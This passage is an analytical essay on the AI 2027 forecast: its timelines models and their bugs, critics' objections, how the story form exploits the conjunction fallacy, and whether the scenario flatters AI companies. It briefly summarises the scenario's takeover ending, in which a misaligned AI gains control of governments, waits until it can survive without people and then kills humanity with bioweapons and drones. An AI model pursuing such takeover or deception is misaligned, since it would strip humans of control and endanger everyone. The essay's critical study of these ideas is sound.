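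Lifland and Jurkovic expected faster doublings for two main reasons. The trend had sped up since 2024, and for people, at least, the step from one-month to two-month tasks seems smaller than the step from one-day to two-day tasks. By the time he spoke to AXRP, Lifland relied more on a third argument. An AI that beats people at everything should succeed at tasks of any length, so its time horizon must eventually become infinite, which only a superexponential curve allows. He now puts about 90% probability on that shape. The argument is reasonable, but it only shows that the curve must bend at some point, which could be in 2045. Lifland recalled that the team assumed each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before because that "seems roughly reasonable". With 5%, the curve reaches his threshold in 51 months, and with 15% it takes 28. METR's data wasn't precise enough to choose between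 these values.

### Benchmarks and gaps

The second method starts from RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research engineering tasks. The forecasters first estimated when AI agents would score 1.5, roughly what the best human would average in eight hours per task. They then listed what such an agent would still lack and estimated how many months of progress at the 2024 pace it would take to close each gap.

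| Gap (median months) | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks, about a month of work | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without tests or detailed instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
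| Total | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The totals are only a rough guide, because each estimate has a long tail of slower outcomes and the medians of such distributions can't just be added together. The simulation then converts these months into calendar time, assuming that AI speeds up research a little at first and a lot by the end, when a superhuman coder arrives. Lifland estimates that such a coder would multiply the pace of algorithmic progress by 8.5, and Jurkovic estimates 5.5. The resulting medians were 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch.

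The second method is more thorough than the first because it allows for the distance between a tidy benchmark and a real job, but most of its numbers are guesses. For work without tests, Lifland guessed three ranges, had OpenAI's o3-mini multiply them, and accepted the result of 0.8 to 45 months because it seemed about right. A critic in *Comments on AI 2027*, a discussion on LessWrong, objected that such forecasts have a poor record because people keep discovering new gaps after AI has closed the ones they listed. A respondent said that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from the real goal, but conceded that people had once thought chess would require general intelligence. The forecasters allow for gaps they haven't identified in the row for "anything else", where FutureSearch's estimate is nearly three times Lifland's.

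### From the coder to superintelligence

The takeoff supplement covers the rest of 2027. For each step between milestones, the team estimated how long human researchers would need without AI help and divided by the speed-up that AI would provide. Lifland gave AXRP the example of a step that would take humans three years, which at five times the speed takes three-fifths of a year. The team set the speed-ups partly by surveying people about how much research would slow with less computing power, and how much better the best researchers are than typical ones. The estimates of human-only time were rougher, and Lifland thinks the method's biggest weakness is that it is hard to know how to ask anyone about them.

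The blogger Steve Newman objected that this squeezes about a hundred years of human research into roughly one. By Amdahl's law, the slowest part of a process limits how much the whole can speed up. If AI makes 95% of the work instantaneous, the other 5% still caps the gain at 20 times. Kokotajlo and colleagues endorsed a reply by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who argued that no slow human part remains once an AI is better than the best human at every research task. He accepted that a shortage of computing power for experiments could still be a serious bottleneck. Greenblatt is right about the logic, so the remaining question is how far choosing experiments better can make up for having too few chips. In 2025 nobody had measured that for AIs better than any human researcher.

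### What the critics found

Peter Johnson, who posts on Reddit as Mambo-12345, noticed that the superexponential curve produces superhuman AI within a few years almost regardless of where it starts. When he reran the simulation with a starting AI that could do only 15 nanoseconds of work instead of 15 minutes, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, and the median was 2035.

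Going from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes takes about 36 extra doublings. These would add more than 13 years at a steady pace, but they delay reaching Lifland's threshold by only eight months on the superexponential curve, because the formula limits the total time for all doublings to 45 months.

In June 2025 a computational physicist known as titotal reviewed the code and the write-up. The physicist credited Johnson and added that the simulation included no uncertainty in the 15-minute starting point or the 10%, though the 10% is among the most important numbers in the model. The curves also fitted the past poorly. When run backwards, the model implied that AI progress was about two-thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022, while Jurkovic's own estimate was that chatbots and coding assistants had sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30%. A three-parameter curve that titotal fitted matched METR's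 data about as well as the superexponential one. In 2030, when the superexponential curve has already reached infinity, titotal's curve gave a horizon of a few months.

In the critique, titotal also found that the simulation did not use the curve the forecasters had fitted to RE-Bench scores. That curve reached a score of 1.5 in 2026. The code instead used date ranges the forecasters had chosen themselves, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. At first titotal called this a falsehood, then withdrew the word because the write-up did list the ranges, but maintained that readers would get the wrong impression.

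The most awkward finding was that the timelines model had not produced a curve published in AI 2027, which is plotted with METR's data and rises to the superhuman coder in early 2027. Alexander had shared a version of the graph as AI 2027's prediction, and Kokotajlo had pointed out that a new model's result was consistent with it. According to the graph's caption, each doubling was 15% easier than the last, while the timelines model used 10%. The graph also left out the two oldest systems, which fitted the curve badly. Lifland then plotted simulation runs that did reach a superhuman coder in March 2027, and he agreed that the published curve did not represent them.

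### The replies

Kokotajlo and colleagues admitted to Johnson that they had built the superexponential trend in a "quick-and-dirty way". They said that nobody should apply it to a sloth, because neither the recent data nor the argument about general skills would support it at that level. That is fair, since many useful formulas fail outside their range, but the insensitivity is also a problem inside the range. If the present ability of AI barely affects the answer, the date comes mostly from the initial doubling time and the 10%, and the forecasters guessed the 10%.

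They also said that benchmarks-and-gaps had influenced their views more, and that they had added the time-horizon version late because it was easier to understand. Benchmarks-and-gaps depends less on the superexponential curve, but it contains its own time-horizon calculation and depends heavily on the assumption that AI will speed up research. When titotal switched that assumption off in Lifland's version, the median date became four years later.

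Lifland had already revised both methods in an update dated 7 May 2025, and he credited Johnson with suggesting or inspiring all the changes. The update made superexponential growth more likely at longer task lengths and put a range around the 10%. The largest correction was for diminishing returns. The original model assumed that an AI that doubled the speed of research would double the rate of progress indefinitely, even though discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out. Fixing this added 13 months to the time-horizon median and 8 months to the other. Altogether, the update moved the time-horizon median from August 2027 to February 2029 and the other from December 2028 to March 2030.

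Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 bounty and conceded the point about the graph, along with several mistakes and unclear passages. They still held that a superhuman coder by 2027 was a serious possibility, and the revised models put the chance of one by the end of that year at about 25% to 40%. They said that the forecast was the least bad one available, and that publishing it let others see their reasoning and improve on it. Other defenders added that anyone who ignores such a model still acts on some forecast, usually an unstated one in which little changes. The critics answered that a model can be the best available and still not be good enough to base life plans on, and titotal recommended plans that would work in very different futures.

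The defence works for the decision to publish, since the published code let strangers find the faults within weeks, but it works less well for the presentation. Lifland acknowledged that the supplement had not prominently stated how much it relied on judgement. He hesitated to add a warning because readers new to the subject might then dismiss a forecast he considered informative, and he admitted that this might be motivated reasoning. The team added the warning in December 2025.

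### The replacement model

The same month, the AI Futures Project replaced both methods with its *AI Futures Model* (2025). The new model keeps METR's trend but ties it to "effective compute", the computing power used in training multiplied by improvements in algorithms. Progress can therefore slow when investment or hiring slows, and speed up when AI takes over research work. In the model's three stages, AI first automates coding, then acquires the research taste of the best human researcher (skill at choosing and interpreting experiments), and then improves itself. In the last stage, each doubling of ability takes less time than the one before if research taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. Otherwise, progress slows until more chips arrive.

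The new model put full coding automation about three to five years later than the old one did. The team attributed more of the change to better modelling of AI's help with research than to new evidence. When they wrote up the new model, they also disclosed another bug in the original code. They had meant to interpolate only the extra speed that AI provides, but the code interpolated the whole multiplier. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the multiplier should have been 1.87 but was 3.06. The bug had made the benchmarks-and-gaps median about nine months too early. It also explains the strange result titotal got by running the model backwards, because the intended formula can never make past research slower than research without AI.

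The new model still depends on judgement. The AI Futures Project say that only some of its parameters have an empirical basis and that "the rest are intuitive guesses". Lifland added about a year and a half to its forecast to allow for unknown mistakes and data shortages. Kokotajlo suspected the forecast was too late, because he felt that coding automation was no more than five years away. Yet he wrote, "I'm mostly just going with what the model says rather than my intuitions."

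In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa counted 33 parameters in the new model and found that the one controlling how much easier each doubling gets could by itself move the automated coder's arrival from 2028 to 2049. He then built a model with eight parameters and no superexponential growth. AI never automates all research in this model, and the tasks left to humans slow the rest, as in Newman's objection. Its median date for 99% automation was still mid-2032. This is decent evidence that advanced automation within a decade doesn't depend on the disputed superexponential growth. It is weaker evidence for 2027, and it isn't independent, because Kwa started from the team's model and took his values largely from other forecasts and from asking around. He also couldn't test the model against the past, because AI had automated very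 little research before 2025.

### Which came first

The order of work shows that the story's date can't have come from the timelines models. Lifland told AXRP that he wrote a first draft in early 2024, when Kokotajlo's median was 2027. Kokotajlo thought then that AIs were already good at most things except long tasks, and that a few more orders of magnitude of training on such tasks might be enough. He also could not find a benchmark that would still be unsaturated after 2027. METR's time-horizon report came out in March 2025, weeks before AI 2027 was published, so a method that extends its trend could not have shaped the December 2024 draft.

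Lifland said the timelines and takeoff forecasts came late and "mainly they were just an explanation of our reasoning". The takeoff forecast did influence the spacing between milestones, however. The team did much of the computing-power forecast early and used its numbers in the plot. They also listed possible AI goals before choosing one for the story.

The timelines supplement mostly accompanies a judgement that the lead author had already made. It did change what the team believed, however. Lifland's median for broadly superhuman AI moved from the mid-2030s to around 2031 as he worked on the forecast and METR's data came in. Kokotajlo's moved later, from 2027 to 2028, in large part because of the model, but the story kept its original date. Readers who see graphs and code beside the text could easily assume that the calculations produced the plot. The website does not claim this, though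 Lifland thought that Alexander and others had sometimes cited the length of the supplements as a reason to take the story seriously.

### Error or advocacy

None of these faults shows by itself that the team was campaigning. Hurried modellers can put a bug in an interpolation formula or neglect diminishing returns whatever result they want. The most suspicious thing about the errors is that the large ones all made the forecast arrival of superhuman coders too early. These were the bug, the treatment of diminishing returns and a slip in Lifland's estimate of how fast agents would become cheap. People who hope for a particular answer tend to check the results they dislike and accept the others, so wishful modelling would produce one-sided errors like these.

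The three errors are also what critics looking for reasons to doubt 2027 would find, and two of them concern closely related assumptions about how AI speeds up its own development. The replacement model erred in the opposite direction, and by November 2026 it had proved too slow. The misleading graph didn't reliably help the team either. Its curve was steeper than the model's own runs, which made the team's 2025 grading look worse.

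Several of the team's choices fit poorly with advocacy. Lifland published an overall median of 2030 beside models that gave him 2027 and 2028, because he suspected that the models were missing something. He and Jurkovic also put FutureSearch's much later dates in the same summary table as their own. A campaigner whose models already supported the desired year would have had little reason to do either. The strongest evidence of advocacy is Lifland's hesitation over the warning, because he was considering how readers would react as well as whether the description was accurate. The hesitation concerned the wording of a supplement, and he disclosed it himself, but it is a small example of what critics allege.

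Firmer evidence of advocacy would have to come from the team's working records. It would count as advocacy, even if every equation were correct, if the team had discarded simulations because the dates came out too late, adjusted parameters after seeing the results until 2027 reappeared, or privately held later dates than the ones they published. No critic has produced evidence of this. Forecasters can guard against the problem by fixing their parameters before they see what the parameters imply. Lifland told AXRP that he did this for the later model, judging how much harder one task length is than another without knowing how his answers would affect the curve. He described no such precaution for the original 0.9.

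## How the story form affects what readers believe

AI 2027 persuades readers largely through its story, which gives dates for a theft, a leaked memo and a committee vote. A reader can skip every model and supplement and still finish it believing that superhuman AI is close. Critics who call it fiction or fear-mongering usually mean that the good storytelling makes these events seem likelier than the evidence supports.

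### Why detail convinces

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, a 1983 paper by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, describes an experiment about an imaginary woman called Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second option can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy. They thought the students were judging how well each option resembled the woman in the description, and the extra detail improved the resemblance.

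They found the same mistake among professional forecasters. At a forecasting congress in 1982, they asked some analysts for the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked others for the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would then suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. The invasion gave the analysts a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to believe, although adding a second event could not make the forecast more probable.

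AI 2027 consists largely of events that cause one another. For example, China steals Agent-2, which tightens the race and gives a frightened committee a motive to keep using Agent-4. Each added event helps the reader understand the next one, but it also makes the whole story less probable.

Simply picturing an event can have a similar effect. The psychologist John Carroll reported in 1978 that asking people to imagine Gerald Ford winning the 1976 presidential election led them to rate a Ford victory as more likely, and that the same happened with Jimmy Carter. Readers of AI 2027 spend perhaps an hour picturing the events it describes.

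The size of the conjunction effect depends on how the question is worded. Tversky and Kahneman also asked people how many of 100 men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and how many were both over 55 and had had one. When the question asked for a count, only 25% made the mistake of giving the second group the higher number. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued that many people in the Linda experiment took "probable" to mean something like "plausible", so their answers were sensible replies to a different question. He may be right, and a reader who finds AI 2027 "likely" may likewise mean only that the story is coherent. That reader would not be making a logical error, but planning around a story because it is coherent would still be a mistake.

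### What the arithmetic shows

Suppose a story has ten steps, each 80% likely given that the earlier ones have happened. A reader could find every step plausible and finish fairly confident in the whole story, but the chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Even at 90% a step, it is only 35%. This calculation doesn't assume that the steps are independent, because each probability is conditional on the earlier steps.

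A second problem is that a story of the most likely future can leave out shocks even when at least one is likely to happen. In the team's example of three independent shocks, each with a 30% chance, there is a 34% chance that none happens. That is still the most likely single combination, since the chance of, say, a market crash without the other two shocks is only 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 15%. A writer looking for the most likely story would therefore leave out all three shocks, although at least one would happen about two times in three.

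Lifland told AXRP that if something very strange has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who always picks the most likely outcome will never include it. Over the 33 months from AI 2027's publication to the end of 2027, the chance that it happens at least once is 1 − 0.97³³, or 63%. Lifland said the team tried to avoid making the story too normal, but probably should have included more wild events. He also saw a drawback to including them, because any particular wild event is improbable and would give critics more to attack. The story with fewer wild events was therefore easier to defend, but probably less like the real future.

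The same arithmetic limits what critics can conclude, because an outcome can be much more likely than any one story about how it happens. If there were thirty ways for AI to take over, each with a 1% chance and no two able to happen together, the chance of a takeover would be 30%, even though each story about it would be 99% likely to be wrong. So critics who show that AI 2027 won't happen as written, which its lead author readily grants, have shown little about whether AI is dangerous.

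### The thriller and its missing odds

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist whom the AI Futures Project thanks among its readers, has made the fullest case against the story form. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, he says that he read a small piece of AI 2027 in draft and found it vivid. He picks out a passage in which the President, who is used to people flattering him and then betraying him, worries that the AIs are doing the same. Marcus enjoyed this as a thriller, but he objects that the website surrounds the story with interactive graphs and citations, so that "it is crafted to look like science".

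He thinks a proper forecast would give a probability for each major step and compare the story with other possible futures. He cites the Linda experiment to explain why readers won't notice that AI 2027 does neither. He then assumes eight independent critical steps, each with a 5% chance. The probability of all eight happening is 0.05⁸, or about one in 26 billion, which he calls "indistinguishable from zero". *The methodological limits of the AI 2027 forecast*, an article in the independent newsletter Future Scouting, repeats the figure as evidence that the scenario fails as a forecast.

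Marcus's number is much too small. He calls 5% per step generous and says he assumes independence for simplicity, but the steps are far from independent. If an American company had AIs doing all its research, Chinese theft, government involvement and a very fast rise in capability would each become much more likely. If the first step has a 5% chance, and each of the other seven has an 80% chance once the step before it has happened, the total is about 1%, more than 200 million times Marcus's figure. The story would still be very unlikely, but people take precautions against 1% risks.

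Marcus is more persuasive when he shows how the writing hides gaps in the explanation. In the story, Agent-2 improves because datacenters full of its copies produce synthetic training data day and night. Marcus points out that companies can make good synthetic data for mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers, but nobody knows how to do it for a question like what a 30% tariff would do to the world economy. The sentence about busy datacenters gives an impression of progress but leaves out how the problem gets solved. The reader learns of Agent-3's arrival partly through a presidential briefing, which moves the story forward but leaves out how anyone built the system. The novelist Ewan Morrison helped Marcus spot these techniques.

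Marcus's most damaging criticism draws on the team's own timelines supplement, which he calls thoughtful. All three of its forecasts allow that a superhuman coder could come much later than 2027, possibly after 2050, and Marcus notes that only one gives even a 50% chance by 2027. "That fact never comes through in all the thrilleresque writing", he writes. Inference Magazine's *Review: AI 2027*, which agrees that progress will be very quick, gives two examples of this uncertainty. Lifland's 80% interval for how long one missing skill would take ran from two weeks to 18 months, and his interval for making agents cheap and fast enough ran from one month to four years. A story with dates has to choose one value from each interval, so the reader sees a single month instead of a range.

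Some of Marcus's doubts about the technology now look wrong. He expected systems like Agent-1 to be demos that still needed debugging for years, whereas METR's staff estimated in November 2026 that AI had done much to speed up research at Anthropic. But his point about hidden uncertainty would hold even if superhuman coders arrived next month, because AI 2027 gives readers a narrower picture in its story than in its supplement.

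Future Scouting makes a harsher version of the charge, that "speculative fiction is dressed up as rigorous analysis". The newsletter's writer calls the graphs and equations "mathiness", a word the economist Paul Romer coined in 2015 for mathematics that decorates an argument without supporting it. The criticism is partly justified for the published curve that didn't come from the timelines model. But the writer relies heavily on Marcus and titotal, and claims that the team ignored chips and datacenters, although one of the five supplements is about computing power.

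More probabilities would not necessarily have fixed the problem. In The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz argues that predictions are guesses, and that what people want affects what they predict. The article compares nine forecasters' 30.5% estimate of the chance that an AI catastrophe kills most of humanity by 2200 with a larger study's 0.38% estimate for AI-caused extinction by 2100. Véliz concludes that we can learn little about the world from numbers so far apart. The two figures cover different periods and different disasters, so the true disagreement is smaller than it looks, but it is still very large. If the AI 2027 team had put "15%" beside the committee vote, readers would have learned how unsure the team was, which is worth knowing, but the team would not have had better grounds for predicting the vote.

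### How the story kills everyone

The race ending has been criticized for being vague about how AI would kill everyone. Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, a LessWrong post, argues that extinction stories spend tens of thousands of words on the computer science of misaligned AI and then cover the killing in "two or three vague paragraphs". Kaveh, a physicist who writes science fiction, uses AI 2027 as his main example. He thinks it treats the world like a chessboard, where a player can be sure of losing to a stronger opponent without knowing which moves will do it. In the physical world, he argues, an attacker has to haul materials across the globe and coordinate an operation everywhere at once without anyone noticing the preparations. Marcus (2026) had already made a similar complaint in September, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*,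 where he says he has never seen anyone who predicts extinction explain "with nuance and sophistication" how a hostile superintelligence would get from wanting to kill everyone to doing it.

AI 2027 describes the attack in a short, vivid passage. The AI releases a dozen biological weapons that spread quietly through major cities, then sets them off with a chemical spray. Drones hunt down survivors in bunkers and submarines, and robots scan the brains of the dead. The passage includes little about who makes the weapons or how they go undetected. The vivid details work like Linda's involvement in the feminist movement in the Linda experiment, making the event easier to picture without giving any reason to think it more likely.

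Kaveh's argument about logistics fits less well, because the AI in the story doesn't need to hide an army. By 2030 it runs much of both governments and has had two years to build factories and robots with their approval. Kaveh's objection is therefore stronger against the story's account of 2028 and 2029, when robots build more robots at a pace that Lifland admits is hard to predict. Lifland told AXRP that the AI waits until 2030 to be sure it can survive without people, though he said the team didn't think much about exactly how long it would wait.

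The authors are less sure of the ending in which AI kills everyone than its vividness suggests. Lifland puts the chance that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone at under 50%, and says many of the authors were close to 50% when they wrote the story. He thinks keeping people alive would take few of such an AI's resources, and that it might care about them slightly. He is far more confident that humans would lose control than that they would die, so the passage readers are most likely to remember is one of the parts the authors are least sure of.

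This gives some support to the charge of fear-mongering, in the sense of frightening people with more than the writer believes. It doesn't settle the charge, because a writer can fairly depict an outcome they think has nearly an even chance, and killing everyone may still have been the AI's most likely single action. Kokotajlo's own estimate of catastrophe was higher than 50%. But a reader who sees only the story can't tell that the authors were nearly evenly split on whether anyone would survive.

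A vivid story can fail to persuade. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Alex Wennerberg (2026) quotes in full the passage in which the AI kills humanity. He accepts that the forecasters are sincere, but writes that very few people outside a small community take the warnings seriously. When he asked at a book talk why activists worried about extinction had so little contact with those who protest against datacenters, the audience laughed. Brain-scanning robots may remind many readers of a film. That resemblance can make a story convincing, but it can also make it ridiculous. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* argues that the AI industry has drawn on a long cultural history of tales about intelligent machines, and that critics should dispute the framing before the numbers. That history probably helps AI 2027 with some readers and harms it with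 others. None of these critics measured how the story affected people's estimates. Someone could test this by giving half of a group the full story and the other half a plain list of its events, then asking both for probabilities.

### Fiction or forecast

Kokotajlo first encountered this confusion at a workshop run by AI Impacts, a think tank where he worked. The organisers asked people to write short stories about the future of AI. He told jasmi.news that some participants, like him, wrote a dated sequence of events starting in the present, while others invented a character and described a day in her life in 2035 with her AI husband. He thinks most fiction is written to entertain or prove a point, and that learning from it is dangerous because its writers, unlike him, aren't trying to represent reality correctly.

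On this account, a forecast differs from fiction in how the writer chose the events, so a thriller-like style doesn't show that AI 2027 is fiction. But readers see only the style, not how the writer made that choice. The NESS's *The AI 2027 Scenario* (2026), an article on a sceptics' website, doesn't settle on one verb in its first sentence, where a group of experts "explores (or “predicts”)" an AI explosion. *Review: AI 2027* recommends reading the text both as a forecast and as speculative fiction meant to convince.

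The division of labour supports Kokotajlo, because Alexander rewrote the prose while the events remained the others' best guess. Lifland told AXRP that Alexander spent much less time on the project than the rest of the team but was probably a very large contributor to its success. If so, much of the story's reach came from its prose, the part with the least evidence behind it. The prose also isn't fully separate from the forecast, because tone can imply claims of its own. When American officials in the story learn that their AI could win the arms race, the committee is "jubilant". That mood is a prediction about how governments behave, though nobody will ever score it. The Inference reviewer finds it extremely unrealistic, arguing that great powers fear anything that could upset nuclear deterrence and that everyone in the room would understand the danger.

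Lifland said the team saw scenarios as a good way to reach a wide audience, because the subject "feels more pressing or real" in a story than in an abstract argument. If people tend to ignore dangers they can't picture, the team could reasonably think this effect corrects an error. But a story has the same effect whether or not its contents are true, so the feeling it produces is not evidence for it.

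Outside the story, the authors have given odds for several of its parts.

| Part of the story | What an author has said about it |
|---|---|
| The whole sequence as written | "Extremely small" chance (Kokotajlo) |
| The particular goals that the AI ends up with | Perhaps 10% or 20%, from memory (Lifland) |
| A misaligned AI kills everyone | Under 50% (Lifland) |
| AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027 | 25% (Alexander) |
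| J.D. Vance wins the 2028 election | Not at all confident that he will even run (Kokotajlo) |

Alexander, whose prose made 2027 feel real, thought a later date was more likely. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, he puts the even-odds date for such AI at 2034. He also gives only a 25% chance that less than three years will pass between AI being able to do these jobs and AI actually doing half of them. Treating the two estimates as independent would give about a 6% chance of both an early arrival and a fast spread. The real figure should be higher, because AI that arrives early through rapid self-improvement would also be good at spreading itself, but it is still far from what a reader of the story would guess.

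Anyone can find these odds, so the team wasn't hiding them. But most of them came later, in interviews and blog posts, which reach fewer people than the story does. Kokotajlo told Jasmine Sun that some people think the team is more confident than it is, though he thinks most don't. Lifland said the title made readers focus on the year more than the team had expected. He also said the team wrote two endings partly because they worried that a single ending would make them look too sure.

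### One best guess or several futures

The two endings of AI 2027, a race and a slowdown, cover a narrower range of futures than they seem to. They split in autumn 2027, after a superhuman coder has appeared and AI has taken over AI research, so a reader who compares them has already accepted both developments. AI 2027 has no branch in which progress stalls or the intelligence explosion fizzles out, yet many of its critics expect one of those outcomes.

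Kokotajlo wants to counter the illusion of certainty with more scenarios. He told Sun that people who could see many possible futures would no longer mistake one of them for the truth, and the team ran a contest to encourage people to write more. It drew about 15 entries, most of them very poor. In one, everything stayed normal until a superintelligence suddenly hacked its way out of a datacenter and took over. In another, the Pope gave a speech and the world moved to global government. Kokotajlo marked both down for plausibility. He praised Rudolf Laine's *The History of the Future*, which goes period by period and covers politics and ordinary life as well as the technology. Lifland was also disappointed by the alternatives people submitted, especially given how much attention AI 2027 had received.

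Others wrote rival versions. Lunt, in *My AI Predictions for 2027*, quotes Alexander's hope that readers would decide the story was "totally wrong, and write their own thing", and then does so, reasoning that gloating at Christmas 2027 wouldn't count without a public prediction. *A Medium Scenario*, another account with dates, opens with the last Moon landing in 1972, when people had just seen a decade of astonishing progress and could not have known it was about to stop. These are useful replies, but a handful of rivals doesn't cover the range of possible futures. Stories that spread widely also tend to be dramatic. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Three Best Pieces of Writing About AI in 2026* (2026) includes among that winter's viral hits "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", in which AI wrecks the mortgage market. Even if many people wrote scenarios, the ones that reached most readers would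 probably not be a fair sample.

Professional foresight teams solve this by publishing contrasting futures together. *Advanced AI: Possible Futures*, published in 2025 by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, describes five scenarios, which are a rapid takeoff, an arms race, a world dominated by a few big AI companies, a turn to diplomacy, and a plateau. The UK Government Office for Science took a similar approach in *AI Scenarios 2030*. Its futures for 2030 include one in which highly capable AI behaves unpredictably and another called "AI disappoints".

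A set of futures protects readers from the effects that Tversky and Kahneman described. Each story may be as vivid as AI 2027, but a reader who pictures a takeoff and then a plateau can't believe in both. Paul Schoemaker, who studies decision-making, argued in 1993 that scenario planners put the conjunction fallacy to good use. Detail makes several unfamiliar futures believable at once, which weakens people's confidence in the one they had assumed. A minister with five futures can look for policies that would work in most of them, which a single story doesn't encourage.

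A set of futures that includes both a plateau and a takeoff can hardly be wrong, because it covers either outcome. Unless the writers attach probabilities, nobody can say in 2030 that they forecast badly, whereas anyone can see the mistakes in AI 2027 about coding benchmarks and Chinese consolidation. Readers can also pick the future that suits them and ignore the others. The writers, meanwhile, can make each story internally consistent without ever deciding which assumptions they believe. When the AI 2027 team tried to write a slowdown ending that didn't rely on solving alignment in two or three months, they couldn't find one whose geopolitics seemed realistic to them. They learned that only because they had limited themselves to events they thought could happen.

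The British scenarios also leave out intervention by the UK government. This suits a document for officials, who can add a policy to each scenario and ask what it would change. It also means that none of them is a prediction for Britain, since the government will do something. AI 2027 instead predicts what officials will do, down to a 6–4 vote. This makes its story more complete, but the story's turning point is a guess about politics.

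The two methods can be combined. In exercises run by the AI Futures Project, participants have three hours to write a scenario with dates in it, and then they read one another's. At one exercise, the organisers taped all the scenarios to a wall, with the fastest futures on one side and the slowest on the other. Kokotajlo told Sun that two people can compare their stories and find where they diverge, for instance where one has an intelligence explosion and the other a gradual change in the economy. Each story is a best guess that can turn out wrong, and readers can see how much the guesses differ.

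## Whether the scenario serves the interests of AI companies

A story that makes superhuman AI feel close also makes the companies building it look valuable, so some critics conclude that AI 2027 works as advertising for the industry, whatever its authors intended. In 2026, others made nearly the opposite accusation, that rich donors pay people who warn about AI to frighten the public into supporting regulation.

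### How a warning could work as an advertisement

Investors pay for the profits they expect a company to make, and a company whose AI could do most paid work would make enormous profits. Anyone who convinces investors that such an AI is more likely than they thought therefore raises the company's share price, even if they also warn that the AI would be dangerous. The warning itself can raise the price, because only a very powerful technology could take over the world.

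AI 2027 could add a great deal to an AI company's value without convincing anyone that its story is likely. A panel beside the text values OpenBrain at $8 trillion in October 2027. OpenAI, its closest real counterpart, was worth $300 billion when the story came out. Ignoring the wait and every other way OpenAI could succeed, an investor buying at that price would break even on average if the story had a 3.75% chance of coming true (300 divided by 8,000). At 7.5%, the fair price would double.

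The fullest version of the accusation of hype comes from SE Gyges, a blogger who went through AI 2027 passage by passage in August 2025. Gyges began with OpenAI's finances. It took in $3.7 billion in 2024, spent about $9 billion, and was heading for a loss of about $8 billion in 2025. It was trying to raise $40 billion, which would cover losses of that size for five years, so Gyges expected it to run out of money by 2030 unless it changed course or found new investors. It couldn't easily raise prices, because rivals offered similar products, and it couldn't cut research without falling behind. In Gyges's view, OpenAI's spending made sense only if some future product earned far more than ChatGPT.

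In AI 2027 that product arrives just in time, and by October 2027 OpenBrain is earning $191 billion a year. Gyges wrote that an OpenAI employee who wanted $40 billion from trusting investors could simply read them the story.

Gyges found the same slant in the details. OpenBrain leads its American rivals by three to nine months, which would justify investing in it over them, and outsiders can hardly check a lead of that size. The American rivals barely appear, and the Chinese one is always behind. Several of OpenBrain's breakthroughs, such as giving models a better memory, are ideas researchers had already tried, but in the story they work extremely well. In the slowdown ending, the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to shut down the projects of the five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain.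 This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. Gyges compared this to an old joke about a start-up that promises investors it will sell its competitors into slavery.

Gyges thought the authors were probably well-intentioned and didn't believe that Kokotajlo was deliberately promoting OpenAI. Gyges pointed to the two years Kokotajlo had spent at the company, which had every reason to circulate facts and arguments favourable to itself. For example, OpenAI needs people to believe that high benchmark scores mean its products are useful, and the timelines behind AI 2027 rely heavily on benchmarks. Gyges also compared the AI safety movement to a religion and OpenAI to a sect that had broken away from it. People who leave a sect tend to keep most of its beliefs, so Kokotajlo could condemn the company's carelessness and still accept its account of where AI is going.

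Gyges suspected that the authors had a professional interest too. The AI in the story is dangerous enough to give officials and think-tank staff more authority, but not so dangerous that OpenBrain has to stop selling a version of it to the public.

The weak point in this argument is that it relies on the forecast coinciding with OpenAI's interests. Any forecast of rapid AI progress suits OpenAI, just as any forecast of a cold winter suits companies that sell heating oil. One reader told Gyges that the same predictions would have had similar effects if someone had written them in complete isolation from OpenAI. To find bias, we need to know whether AI 2027's mistakes favoured the company. Some did, such as OpenBrain's long lead and the modelling errors that made superhuman coders arrive too early. But the team's revenue estimate for 2025 was slightly low, and by November 2026 AI seemed to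 be speeding up AI research sooner than in the story.

Gyges also made mistakes. One was offering to bet any amount that OpenAI's coding tools wouldn't make its algorithmic progress 50% faster than its competitors', when AI 2027 compares OpenBrain with the same company working without AI. Gyges admitted the misreading when a reader pointed it out, but still doubted the claim. The financial argument has also weakened, since OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion in 2025, several times what it took in during 2024. The company may still need a much better product to justify its spending, but its existing products have sold far better than Gyges's account suggests.

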